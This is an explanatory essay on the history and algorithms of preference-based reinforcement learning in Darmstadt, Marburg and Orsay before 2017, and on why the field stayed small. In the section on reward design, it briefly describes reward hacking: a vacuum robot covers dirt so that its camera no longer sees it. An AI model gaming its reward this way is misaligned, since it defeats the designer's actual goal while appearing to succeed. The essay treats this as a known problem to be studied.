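# Why European preference-based reinforcement learning stayed small before 2017

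## What preference-based reinforcement learning was, and how small it stayed

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training a robot or a software agent from comparisons. A person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A learning program adjusts the agent's behaviour to fit that choice, and the agent tries again. Between 2011 and 2016 three research groups, at Darmstadt and Marburg in Germany and at Orsay near Paris, did more than half of the published work on these methods. Only about twenty papers on these methods appeared in those years, by a count based on a survey that members of the groups later wrote.

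Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) uses numbers where PbRL uses comparisons. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at each moment in some state (its position, camera image and battery level) and takes some action, such as driving forward or turning. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s. A trajectory, τ = {s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ}, records the states and actions of one complete run, from leaving the dock to returning to it. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every step, perhaps plus one for each patch of dirt removed and a small deduction for each second that passes. Over many runs, the learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total reward along the trajectory. Researchers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below one, so that earlier rewards count more than later ones.

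PbRL keeps nearly all of this and drops the reward. The owner watches two runs and says which she prefers, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem by six ingredients. Five come from the standard model of RL: the possible states, the possible actions, the distribution of starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the discount γ. The sixth, which replaces the reward function, is ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂. It has to be a probability because judges make mistakes. The learner never observes ρ, only a list of answers drawn from it.

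Many of the methods simplify further by assuming that the judge never errs and can always choose. But an owner who cares about both quiet and thoroughness may be unable to choose between a quieter run and a more thorough one.

A comparison also carries much less information than a score. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and it does not show which of the several hundred steps in a run led to the preference. But the judge does not have to invent a number. Wirth and colleagues hoped that this would open RL to non-experts and to tasks for which nobody had managed to write a good reward.

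### Why a reward function is hard to write

Wirth and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to four problems. They illustrate the best known, reward hacking, with the vacuum cleaner. Suppose the robot gets its reward when its camera no longer detects any dirt. It can then earn the same reward by covering the dirt as by removing it, even though the designer wanted a clean floor.

Reward shaping is a more everyday problem. If the only reward comes when the whole room is clean, a robot that starts out driving at random will almost never receive it, and so has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for moving towards a dirty corner. They are then using rewards both to define the goal and to guide the robot to it, and these purposes can conflict. If the reward for approaching dirt is too large, the best policy may be to approach,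 back off and approach again. Wirth and colleagues write that the right balance is often very difficult to find, and cite work in which small changes to the reward values substantially changed an agent's performance.

Some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty. In one example, a simulated cancer treatment, an agent chooses doses and must avoid the patient's death at any cost. But an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms. Every treatment with any risk of death then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in two. The designer therefore has to pick a finite number, which sets how much a patient's life counts against, say, the side effects of a drug, even though nothing in the problem determines what that number should be.

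The remaining problem is a more general version of this one. Most tasks have several objectives, a single reward has to weigh them against each other, and often nobody knows the weights. In practice the designer guesses, trains an agent, looks at what it does and guesses again. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) describes this as working backwards from the desired behaviour to the rewards that would produce it. It quotes a survey of RL in healthcare, which found that the weights for trading a drug's efficacy against its toxicity depend heavily on personal experience, which differs from person to person.

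It is less clear that preferences solve all four problems. They clearly help with shaping and with trade-offs, since a judge who compares whole runs weighs the objectives herself. Whether they help with hacking depends on what the judge sees. An owner will mark down a run if she watches the robot push dust under the rug, but may not if she sees only the finished room. On catastrophic outcomes, Wirth and colleagues concede towards the end of the survey that PbRL could not yet perform risk-averse optimisation, meaning that no existing method could guarantee a bound on the worst case.

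Another known way to avoid writing a reward function was to have an expert demonstrate the task. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward from such demonstrations. This requires an expert who can do the task, and because every trajectory comes from her, the method cannot get feedback on anything she did not show. The French group's *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) starts from swarm robotics, where many small, unreliable robots have to achieve something together. An expert can hardly write a reward for one member of the swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but she can look at two swarms and judge which came closer to what she wanted.

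### Who the groups were

In the Knowledge Engineering Group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, the main authors were Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth. The Marburg group included Eyke Hüllermeier, who later moved to Paderborn, Weiwei Cheng and, by 2013, Róbert Busa-Fekete. Both groups came to RL from preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts rankings from comparisons. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had edited a book on it in 2010. In 2011, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, a joint Marburg–Darmstadt paper, as a first step towards integrating preference learning and RL.

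Their complaint about rewards was a bit different from the French one. In the longer journal version, *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argue that in many real domains numerical feedback is not readily available, or that researchers define it arbitrarily because the algorithms require numbers. A favourite example was chess, where commentators use symbols to mark a move as good, dubious or a blunder. Large databases of annotated games exist, but the symbols are not quantities. TU Darmstadt's project page, *Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback*, describes a plan that was mostly theory and method, with two case studies to follow, one in game playing and one in medicine.

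The third group was TAO, a team at Orsay that INRIA (the French national institute for computer science) ran with the research council CNRS and the Université Paris-Sud. In 2011 Michèle Sebag, Marc Schoenauer and their doctoral student Riad Akrour set out a four-step loop in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program uses the ranking to learn to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to look for a better candidate. They wanted to do this without a simulator, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm of robots grows quickly with the size of the swarm, and because real robots of the same make differ too much for the simulation to be accurate.

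That paper and the Marburg–Darmstadt one both appeared in the 2011 proceedings of the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD. So the approach had at least two starting points, robotics in France and preference learning in Germany, and the researchers soon made contact. In September 2013 Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz opened a one-day workshop, *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback*, at the same conference in Prague. Sebag gave the invited talk, and Akrour, Wirth and Busa-Fekete all sat on the programme committee. The programme lists ten contributed talks, four of them with authors from the three groups. One of the four, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, was a German–French collaboration with authors from Marburg, INRIA's centre at Lille and a Paris university laboratory.

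"School" is therefore only a convenient label. The workshop's organisers said its main purpose was to unify research that people were pursuing "in a rather disconnected manner", and they meant a wider field than PbRL, one that also included learning from demonstrations and from several rewards at once.

The closest personal link came afterwards, when Akrour, a leading author of the French work, moved to Darmstadt. By his own account, he finished his doctorate in 2014 and then spent more than six years at Darmstadt. He worked with Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann rather than in Fürnkranz's group, on robotics and a technical question in ordinary RL. Neumann co-wrote a preference paper with Wirth and Fürnkranz in 2016, and the three of them wrote the 2017 survey with Akrour. But the survey's overview of algorithms includes no paper by Akrour later than 2014, so his move did not prolong the French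 work.

### How small it was

That overview is the best available measure of the field's size. Wirth and colleagues sort the algorithms they know of into fifteen rows, which cover 21 papers. One is the 2017 paper that introduced deep networks to the field, and the three groups wrote eleven of the other twenty. Here are those twenty by year of publication, with the venues where the eleven appeared:

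| Year | Papers in the overview | By the three groups | Where the groups published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 | ECML PKDD |
| 2012 | 6 | 3 | ECML PKDD; the journal *Machine Learning*; a workshop at the European AI conference ECAI |
| 2013 | 4 | 3 | the conferences IDA and ACML; a workshop at the robotics conference ICRA |
| 2014 | 4 | 2 | the conference ICML; *Machine Learning* |
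| 2015 | 3 | 1 | an IEEE journal on AI in games |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | the conference AAAI |

Thirteen people wrote the eleven papers, and Fürnkranz was an author of six. The German Research Foundation supported the survey through a priority programme on autonomous learning, and a European robotics project also supported it.

Members of the school compiled this list, so they are unlikely to have overlooked their own papers but may have missed other people's. They were also generous about what counts. They include two papers on the board game Othello in which nobody stated a preference, and the program simply treated the moves players made as better than the moves they passed over. The overview also leaves out some of the groups' own minor work, such as the talk that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag gave at the 2013 workshop, and it counts the Marburg–Darmstadt conference paper only through its journal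 version. Different choices would change the total by a handful, perhaps to twenty-five, and the field would still be small.

The three European groups published some of their work in prominent venues. *Machine Learning* is a leading journal, and ICML and AAAI are large international conferences with demanding reviewers. But only one of the eleven papers appeared at ICML (in 2014) and one at AAAI (in 2016), while much of the rest went to workshops and smaller meetings. None appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the other big machine learning conference. NIPS did publish two preference papers by other researchers. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned policies from comparisons of short trajectories, and in 2013, Jain and colleagues taught robot arms to move household objects. So the idea was not confined to the three European groups, and its reception cannot be explained entirely by who they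 were or where they published.

Participants in the field described it more favorably. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz opened their preliminary survey at the Prague workshop, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by claiming that the approach "has gained significant popularity over the years". In the same sentence, they admitted that it was still unclear what exactly preference learning was. They then described five algorithms, four from the three groups and one from Wilson.

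Both descriptions can be true. The overview lists one paper for 2010, one for 2011 and six for 2012, so anyone working in the area in 2013 had good reason to think it was growing fast. Survey writers also have an interest in the importance of their subject, and a sentence about growing popularity is nearly a convention in surveys. The later figures are harder to reconcile with growth. When Wirth and colleagues submitted the full survey in December 2016, the overview's count had fallen for two years running, to a single paper, yet they still wrote in the abstract that PbRL was gaining "traction in recent years". Numbers this small are noisy, and one doctoral student finishing can account for much of the drop, but they show no sign of a field about to grow.

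In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used deep reinforcement learning, in which many-layered neural networks represent the policy, to train agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Laboratories later applied the approach to language models and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Akrour treats as another name for preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL).

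The papers document what the groups built and tested, but why so few others took up the method before 2017 is mostly a matter of inference. One possible explanation is that the groups rarely used human judges. A program usually answered in their place by consulting a reward hidden from the learner, and such results may not have persuaded anyone that the method worked with people. Another is that the tasks were small and the methods didn't use deep networks. The groups also tried to ask the judge as few questions as possible, which could have steered them away from methods that need a lot of data and improve with it. Or the cause may have been largely outside their work, in research fashion and the lack of anyone who needed an agent trained on human judgement. The answer also affects whether the laboratories' later work should be seen as adding new ideas or mainly scale and engineering.

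## How the school's algorithms learned from preferences

A preference compares two particular runs, but an agent has to act in situations that neither run contained. Every algorithm in this field therefore has to learn something more general from the judge's answers, and Wirth and colleagues sort the algorithms by what they learn. A few adjust the policy directly until it wins comparisons. A few learn a preference relation, a model that predicts which of two options the judge would pick. The rest learn a utility function, a numerical score that agrees with the judge's choices, and then search for a policy that scores well. Utility functions take up eleven of the fifteen rows in the survey's overview, and the other two approaches take up two rows each.

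Utilities were popular because a program that has a score can evaluate a new run without asking anyone. But any errors in the score carry over to the policy, and a single score cannot show that the judge finds two runs incomparable.

Whatever their algorithms learned, the researchers had to work out which steps of a run led to a preference, a difficulty known in RL as the temporal credit assignment problem. A program can avoid the problem by asking about single actions, such as whether to turn left or right, but then the judge has to foresee where each action would lead. Whole runs are the easiest to judge, and Wirth and colleagues say this is why most algorithms use them and leave credit assignment to the program.

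### Scoring whole runs

In the French group's *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the policy is a small neural network that turns the readings of eight infrared sensors into two motor commands. Akrour and colleagues tried learning the judge's preferences as a function of the network's 121 adjustable parameters, but the robot learned very little. Their follow-up paper a year later gives a plausible explanation. The judge sees only the robot's behaviour, and a tiny change in the parameters can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run.

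The group described each run by the robot's sensor and motor readings, ten values recorded at every time step. The program compares each new reading with a list of earlier ones. If it differs from every reading on the list by more than a threshold ε on at least one sensor or motor, the program adds it as a new sensor state. One such state might correspond to "wall close on the left, driving forward". The program then represents the run as a histogram μ, where μ[i] is the fraction of time the robot spent close to sensor state i.

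This suits swarm robotics because nobody has to choose features by hand and the robot can do the computation on board. But a histogram discards the order of events, and two places that look the same to an infrared sensor share one entry. The number of sensor states also grows exponentially as ε shrinks, which Akrour and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. In their experiments they set ε to 0.45, which kept the number of states below 1,000.

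Training starts with two policies, which the judge puts in order. After each new demonstration, the program fits a linear utility to her ranking of all the policies so far:

U(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩ = w[1]μ[1] + w[2]μ[2] + …

A positive weight means that time spent in that sensor state speaks for a policy, and a negative weight that it speaks against it. To find the weights, the program uses a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the simplest set of weights that separates better from worse by a clear margin. It solves this problem:

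minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the judge ranked μᵢ above μⱼ.

The constraint requires the better run to score at least one point more than the worse one. The slack ξᵢⱼ measures how far the weights fall short of this margin, and the constant C sets how heavily each shortfall counts. Among weights that meet the constraints equally well, the term ½‖w‖² selects the smallest.

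Suppose there are three sensor states: wall ahead, open floor, and wall alongside. In one run the robot is mostly stuck in front of a wall, and its time is split among the states in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In another the proportions are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the judge prefers this run. Subtracting the first histogram from the second gives d = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If C is large enough to rule out slack (the "hard-margin" case), the smallest w with ⟨w, d⟩ ≥ 1 is d divided by ‖d‖² = 0.42, or about (−1.19, 0.24, 0.95).

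With these weights, the worse run scores −0.69 and the better one 0.31, exactly one point apart. The robot then tries a new policy without showing it to the judge and gets the histogram (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). This run scores −0.12 + 0.05 + 0.67 = 0.60, so the program predicts that she would prefer it to both earlier runs.

A linear score favours extremes, though. The histogram with the highest possible score is (0, 0, 1), which describes a robot that follows the wall all the time. A judge who wants a mix of states cannot express that through these weights. Further answers will change which state has the largest weight, but the program will always push the robot to spend as much time in that one state as its body and surroundings permit.

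A more immediate difficulty is how the method treats states that neither run reached. Suppose that there is a fourth sensor state, "another robot nearby", and that it is one of these. Both histograms then have a zero in fourth place, and so does d. The fourth weight has no effect on the constraint, and any value other than zero makes ‖w‖² larger, so the minimisation sets it to zero. A candidate with the histogram (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5), which spends half its time near another robot, scores only 0.19. A search that relied on U alone would discard it in favour of the candidate that scores 0.60, even if the judge wanted the robot to meet others.

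Akrour and colleagues therefore had the robot maximise U(μ) + αE(μ), where E measures how much a policy differs from those the judge has already seen. To compare two policies, the program counts the sensor states that only the first visited (a), only the second visited (b), and both visited (c), and computes

Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) √(b + c)).

E is the smallest Δ between the candidate and any earlier policy. It is −1 for the candidate that stays within the three familiar states, since Δ is −1 for two policies that visit the same states. It is −0.58 for the candidate that reaches the fourth state. The robot therefore shows the judge the second candidate if α is above roughly 0.96, and the first if α is lower. The program raises α when a new demonstration improves on the earlier ones and lowers it a little after each failure.

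The search is an evolution strategy. The program keeps the best policy so far, makes seven copies with random changes to the parameters, runs them all, and continues with whichever does best. If the policy improves, the next changes are larger; otherwise they are smaller. After five or ten rounds, the robot shows its best policy to the judge. With ten rounds, the program tries seventy policies between preference queries. The strategy uses only the final score of each run, so there is no need to determine which steps produced it.

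### Choosing what to show next

The weight α is rather arbitrary, because it rewards the robot for reaching new states regardless of how likely the judge is to care about them. The 2012 algorithm, APRIL, keeps the histograms and the linear utility but chooses the next demonstration in a more principled way. It also simplifies the judge's task, since she compares each new run only with the best one so far.

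Akrour and colleagues start from the fact that many sets of weights agree with the answers given up to that point. The support vector machine picks one of them and ignores the rest. APRIL considers the whole set, W, known as the version space. Let u* be the histogram of the best run so far and u that of a candidate. The expected utility of selection is

EUS(u) = E over w in W [ max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u*⟩) ].

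The maximum is there because the robot will keep whichever run the judge prefers. If she turns down the new one, the robot still has the old one and has lost only a query. One can also write the formula as two cases:

EUS(u) = P(u ≻ u*) · E[⟨w, u⟩ | u ≻ u*] + P(u* ≻ u) · E[⟨w, u*⟩ | u* ≻ u].

In the example with two candidates, APRIL's criterion favours exploration without a separate term for it. If all weight vectors of length one that agree with the judge's single answer are equally likely, the familiar candidate, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0), has about a 77% chance of being better than the current best run. The unfamiliar candidate, which spends half its time in the fourth state, has only a 46% chance. But the familiar one resembles the current best run, so any improvement would be small. The unfamiliar one might be much better or much worse, and if it's worse, the robot keeps the run it has. Averaged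 over all the weights, showing the familiar candidate adds 0.09 to the score of the run the robot keeps, and showing the unfamiliar one adds 0.11.

Averages like these are hard to compute when there are hundreds of sensor states and several answers, so the group used an approximation. For each candidate run, the program solves the support vector problem twice. It first pretends that the judge preferred the new run, which gives weights w⁺, and then that she preferred the old one, which gives w⁻. The approximate criterion for a policy is the average, over runs u of that policy, of

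⟨w⁺, u⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, u*⟩ / F(w⁻),

where F is the value of the quantity that the support vector machine minimises. If an answer fits well with the earlier ones, small weights are enough to satisfy all the constraints, F is small, and the answer counts as likely. Nothing guarantees that 1/F behaves like a probability, but in the example it comes close. It puts the chance that the judge prefers the familiar candidate at 80% (the exact figure was 77%), and for the unfamiliar one at 43% instead of 46%. Akrour and colleagues also compared their criterion with an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, and found good agreement that got gradually worse as the number of dimensions rose to 100. They concede that the approximation gives up the near-optimality guarantees of the original criterion.

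### Allowing for a judge who errs

If the judge gives one wrong answer, a program that uses a version space permanently excludes the weights that describe what she wants. In the 2013 workshop paper *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag replaced the version space with a probability distribution over weights and added a model of how judges err.

The model assumes that people make mistakes when two runs are about equally good. Let z be the true difference in utility between u and u′. If z is larger than some threshold δ, the judge always picks the better run. Within the threshold, the probability that she prefers u is

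P(u ≻ u′) = ½ + z/(2δ),

so that she guesses at random when z is zero. Since nobody knows δ, the program treats every value between zero and a maximum M as equally likely, and averages over them. For any z between −M and M this gives

P(u ≻ u′) = ½ + (z/2M)(1 + log(M/|z|)).

The judge answers correctly about 66% of the time when the difference is a tenth of M, about 92% of the time when it is half of M, and always when it is M or more. An answer that contradicts a set of weights now makes those weights less plausible, but rules them out only if they imply a difference of M or more.

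The group let each judge's δ vary from answer to answer, because with a fixed δ a single very large mistake could prevent the robot from finding weights that explain all the other answers. A varying δ could slow learning, but it also suits judges who change their minds about the task.

They proved that choosing pairs of runs by expected utility of selection remains nearly optimal under this model. It falls short of the ideal one-step-ahead criterion, which would take much more computation, by at most about a twentieth of M.

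*Programming by Feedback*, the French group's 2014 ICML paper, uses the same model of error, according to Wirth and colleagues' table of likelihood functions. By then the group could search for policies with an evolution strategy, as before, or treat the weight of each state as a reward and apply an ordinary RL algorithm. Akrour and colleagues had already described the second option in the workshop paper. However, the RL version of the 2014 algorithm required a large set of transitions recorded in advance, which Wirth and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

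### Ranking actions without a score

The Marburg and Darmstadt researchers at first wanted to avoid scores altogether. An agent choosing between two actions needs to know which is better, and Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that learning how much better is needlessly complicated. The researchers also wanted to let judges leave some pairs of runs unranked.

This makes it harder to compare policies. A policy usually produces different runs each time, and runs can't be averaged without numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead use a form of stochastic dominance, in which one policy is at least as good as another if, for every possible run, it is at least as likely to produce that run or a better one. In their example, D is the best of four outcomes, A is the worst, and B and C lie between them but are incomparable with each other. One policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2,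 0.2 and 0.5, and the other with 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy dominates because it has a higher chance of B or better (0.7 against 0.5), of C or better (0.7 against 0.2), and of D (0.5 against 0.1). Often neither of two policies dominates the other, so a task can have several optimal policies.

Their algorithm, preference-based approximate policy iteration, needs little of this theory. It adapts a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003 for ordinary rewards. It uses rollouts, which are simulated runs that begin in a chosen state with a chosen action and then follow the current policy. To compare two drug doses for a patient in a given condition, the program might simulate ten pairs of treatments. Each pair has one treatment that starts with the first dose and one that starts with the second, and the current policy sets all later doses. The program counts how often each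 dose led to the better result, leaving out pairs whose results can't be compared. If a statistical test finds a clear difference, the program records which dose is better in that state.

After doing this for a sample of states, the program has a list of entries of the form "in state s, action a is better than action b". To extend these preferences to states outside the sample, the group drew on its background in preference learning and used label ranking. Label ranking is the task of predicting the order of a fixed set of labels for a new object. If the states are the objects and the actions are the labels, a label ranker is a policy, since the agent can take the highest-ranked action.

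The method trains one small model for every pair of actions, which for k actions makes k(k − 1)/2 models. Each takes the state as input and splits one vote between its two actions. Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight or turn right. The left–straight model gives 0.7 of its vote to left, the left–right model gives 0.4 to left, and the straight–right model gives 0.2 to straight. Left then has 1.1 votes, straight 0.5 and right 1.4, so the robot turns right. The program then runs new rollouts with this improved policy, trains new models, and repeats until the policy stops changing much or the program reaches a limit on rounds.

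The pairwise method makes better use of the simulations than its predecessor, Lagoudakis and Parr's method, which trains a classifier to predict the best action. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their method with a variant of the earlier one that learns from a state only if one action is clearly better than all the others, which is rare when many actions are similar. In a pole-balancing task with nine actions, that variant could use about 27% of the sampled states and the pairwise method about 78%.

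But the method needs a simulator that can start from any state the program chooses, which for a real robot or patient means having a good model of the world. This dependence comes from a gap in the theory. Ordinary RL relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. This lets an algorithm pass information from one state back to the state before it. Fürnkranz and colleagues write that they would need an equivalent for preferences to build a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, and that they did not have one. Without it, the program has to test the actions in every sampled state by playing them out to the end.

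Two papers that Wirth and Fürnkranz published in 2013 tried to learn more from each run. If two runs pass through some of the same states and the judge prefers one run, some of the choices made in those shared states were probably responsible. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the first algorithm computes the probability that any single choice was responsible, and so gets many uncertain action preferences from one comparison of whole runs. The second needs still fewer comparisons, but only because it assumes that every time step contributed equally to the result. Many tasks violate that assumption, such as when a single action sends a vacuum cleaner down the stairs. Both algorithms also store a value for each combination of a state and two actions, so they apply only to tasks with a small number of discrete states and actions.

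In chess, by contrast, Wirth and Fürnkranz learned a utility. Commentators use symbols to rate positions as well as moves, for example "White is better", and two rated positions give a preference between states. A ranking support vector machine can learn a linear score for positions from such pairs, much as the French group learned one for histograms. A commentator who calls a position better has already thought about how the game will continue, so she has solved the credit assignment problem. The program then chooses the move that leads to the position with the highest score. This works because the rules of chess determine the position after each move, whereas a robot has no such rules for the results of its actions.

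### Racing policies against each other

Direct policy learning needs neither a score nor a model of the judge. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, whose papers of 2013 and 2014 are the school's only work of this kind, kept a set of candidate policies and compared them in pairs. In Wirth and colleagues' account, the program picks two policies, runs each from the same starting state, and asks which run is better. The share of comparisons that one policy wins estimates the probability that it beats the other, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The goal is to find the policy with the highest sum of winning probabilities against all the others. This sum ranks the policies even if they beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

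The difficulty is deciding when a policy has lost often enough to drop it. For this the authors use the Hoeffding bound, a general result about averages. After n comparisons, the true winning probability lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed share, except with probability δ. If a policy has won 65% of 50 comparisons, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.19, and the true figure could still be below one half. After 200 comparisons with the same share the margin is 0.10, so the policy is almost certainly the better of the two. The program drops a candidate as soon as the bound shows that it is not among the best, and spends the remaining comparisons on the close cases. An evolution strategy known as CMA-ES then produces new candidates from the survivors. Besides shifting its random changes towards successful policies, it learns which combinations of parameters to change together.

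This approach makes very few assumptions. It doesn't need features, a linear utility or a known set of actions, and it works even when judges cannot decide. But it learns very little from each answer. Comparing two policies gives no information about a third, so each new generation needs a new set of comparisons. Under the bound, halving the margin also takes four times as many answers.

The other direct method, which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012, does reuse the judge's answers. It rates a policy as more plausible the more its runs resemble those the judge preferred, so somebody has to define how to measure that resemblance. Wirth and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and that the ordinary geometric distance Wilson's group used is a poor measure when states have many dimensions.

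### Recovering a reward for single steps

By 2016 the Darmstadt researchers had returned to numbers. The algorithm that Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann presented at AAAI that year learns from comparisons of whole runs, but what it learns is a score for each single step. Wirth and colleagues give the construction. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features of a state and an action. The features of a run are the sum over its steps, ψ(τ) = Σ φ(sₜ, aₜ), and its utility is linear in them:

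U(τ) = ⟨θ, ψ(τ)⟩ = Σ ⟨θ, φ(sₜ, aₜ)⟩ = Σ U(sₜ, aₜ).

So the same parameters θ that explain the judge's preference between two runs also assign a value to every step. The sum has no discount factor, because the judge should not have to weight early events more than late ones.

The algebra was not new. If all runs have the same length, the French group's histogram is a sum over time steps, divided by their number. In the example above, the weight of −1.19 for "wall ahead" is in effect a small penalty for each moment the robot spends there. In 2011 the French group did not use this, and gave only the total to an evolution strategy. Their later algorithms did treat the weights as rewards. The 2016 paper added a way to do so without a model of the environment or transitions recorded beforehand. The survey's overview lists what each algorithm requires, and the 2016 algorithm is the only one by the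 three groups with no entry for a known model, pre-recorded data, a particular form of policy, or a short list of states or actions.

The algorithm alternates between learning about the judge and improving the policy. It computes a probability distribution over θ from the answers so far, using a mixture model of the judge's errors. With N answers, the model gives probability (N − 1)/N to a judge who never errs and 1/N to one who errs more often the closer the two runs are. After twenty answers, a θ that narrowly contradicts one of them becomes about forty times less plausible than a θ that narrowly agrees with it, though further answers can still outweigh that penalty.

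With a utility for each step, the algorithm can use the Bellman equation, which was missing from the 2012 work. Least-squares temporal difference learning estimates the long-term value of states from the agent's past transitions. Those transitions remain valid when the judge's answers change the utility, because the judge's preferences don't affect how actions change the agent's state. The agent only has to recompute the rewards along its old runs. Wirth and colleagues note that most other model-free methods could not reuse their runs in this way.

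The algorithm improves the policy with relative entropy policy search, which makes actions with higher estimated value more likely but limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. The limit matters because the utility is still a rough estimate, and a policy that fully optimized it would end up in situations for which the judge has given no preferences.

The choice of queries became simpler than in APRIL. In each round the agent produces several runs with its current policy, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and asks the judge to compare it with the best run so far. The algorithm has no separate bonus for exploring what the judge might like. It relies on randomness in the policy to produce enough variety for learning about both the environment and the judge. Wirth justifies this in his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017),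 by arguing that such undirected exploration scales better to spaces with many dimensions.

Scoring a run by adding up its single steps assumes that the judge's opinion of the run is a sum of her opinions about its parts, each of which depends only on what the agent's description of the state contains. An owner who wants the kitchen cleaned before the hallway violates this assumption, unless the robot's state includes a record of which rooms it has finished. So does an owner who notices something that the robot cannot sense. In either case, the learned reward will be wrong in places, however many answers she gives.

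The method also takes the features as given. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann relaxed this requirement with Gaussian kernels, which describe a state by its similarity to states the agent has already encountered, so the utility can be a nonlinear function of the original measurements. But someone still has to supply measurements in which similar numbers mean similar situations.

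## The first explanation: simulated preferences instead of people

The algorithms described so far depend on a judge to compare runs. In most of the school's experiments, the judge was a simulated oracle, a program with access to a reward hidden from the learner. When the learner submits two runs, the oracle adds up the reward along each and returns the one with the higher total. In pole balancing, where an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, a run that lasts 200 steps beats one that lasts 150. After training, the researchers use the same hidden reward to measure how good the policy is.

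In their survey, Wirth and colleagues single out three applications: a robot that hands over a bottle, robot arms that move household objects, and chess. Nearly all other approaches, they write, used toy tasks from ordinary RL and derived the preferences from numerical returns. Applied to the school's eleven papers in their overview, that description gives roughly this picture:

| Papers | Tasks | Source of the preferences |
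|---|---|---|
| Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011 and 2012 | robots in a maze and an arena; a car on a hill; a simulated cancer treatment | a program |
| Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012 | three simulations, including pole balancing | a program |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz, two papers of 2013 | three benchmark tasks | a program |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2013 and 2014 | one simulated task | a program |
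| Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016 | four benchmark tasks | a program |
| *Programming by Feedback*, 2014 | benchmark tasks; a Nao robot | a program; for the Nao, a user |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012 and 2015 | chess | people who annotated published games |

So eight of the eleven papers probably contain no human judgement. The groups had promised a way for non-experts to teach agents tasks for which nobody could write a reward function, but their experiments usually used tasks with a known reward function and involved no non-experts. Readers who already had a reward function had little reason to replace it with comparisons, and those without one could not tell from the results whether a person would answer well enough. This is a guess about how readers reacted, since hardly anyone recorded their reactions, but it is a fairly natural one.

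A simulated judge also makes the learner's job easier. Most of these algorithms assume that the judge values a run as the sum of its parts, which is exactly true of an oracle that adds up rewards but may not be true of a person. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who worked outside the three groups, went further in their 2012 experiments and drew the answers from the same statistical model that their learner used to interpret them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Wilson's methods could work with real human feedback. They had an interest in setting their own work apart, but their remark is the most direct evidence that simulated answers left an informed reader unconvinced.

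The school also drew conclusions about teaching from experiments that had no human teachers. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, compared APRIL, the French group's query-choosing algorithm, with inverse reinforcement learning on the hill-climbing car and the cancer simulation. Inverse reinforcement learning received the best of 1,000 trajectories as its demonstration. APRIL caught up after about 15 answers, and Sebag concluded that a demonstration was worth about 15 bits of feedback. That may be right for a judge who never errs, but a person who makes mistakes provides less than one bit per answer, by an amount that varies from person to person.

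### The trials with people

The French group knew this because it had tried its method on a real robot. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes the trial, in which a small wheeled robot called an e-puck had to drive up to a second robot that stood still with its lights on. This was a simplified version of a swarm task in which robots dock to form a larger machine. The e-puck's camera took four images a second, each 52 by 39 pixels. The researchers defined sixteen states from the position of the lights in the image: five distances combined with three directions, plus one for "nothing in sight". The robot could stay put, drive forwards or backwards, or turn left or right.

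The robot carried out a policy for 80 time steps, and the judge answered by triggering its sensors. The front sensors meant "better than the best run so far", the rear sensors meant "worse", and the side sensors meant "neither". The judge then put the robot back at its starting point. The group ran the procedure five times, and each time the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers.

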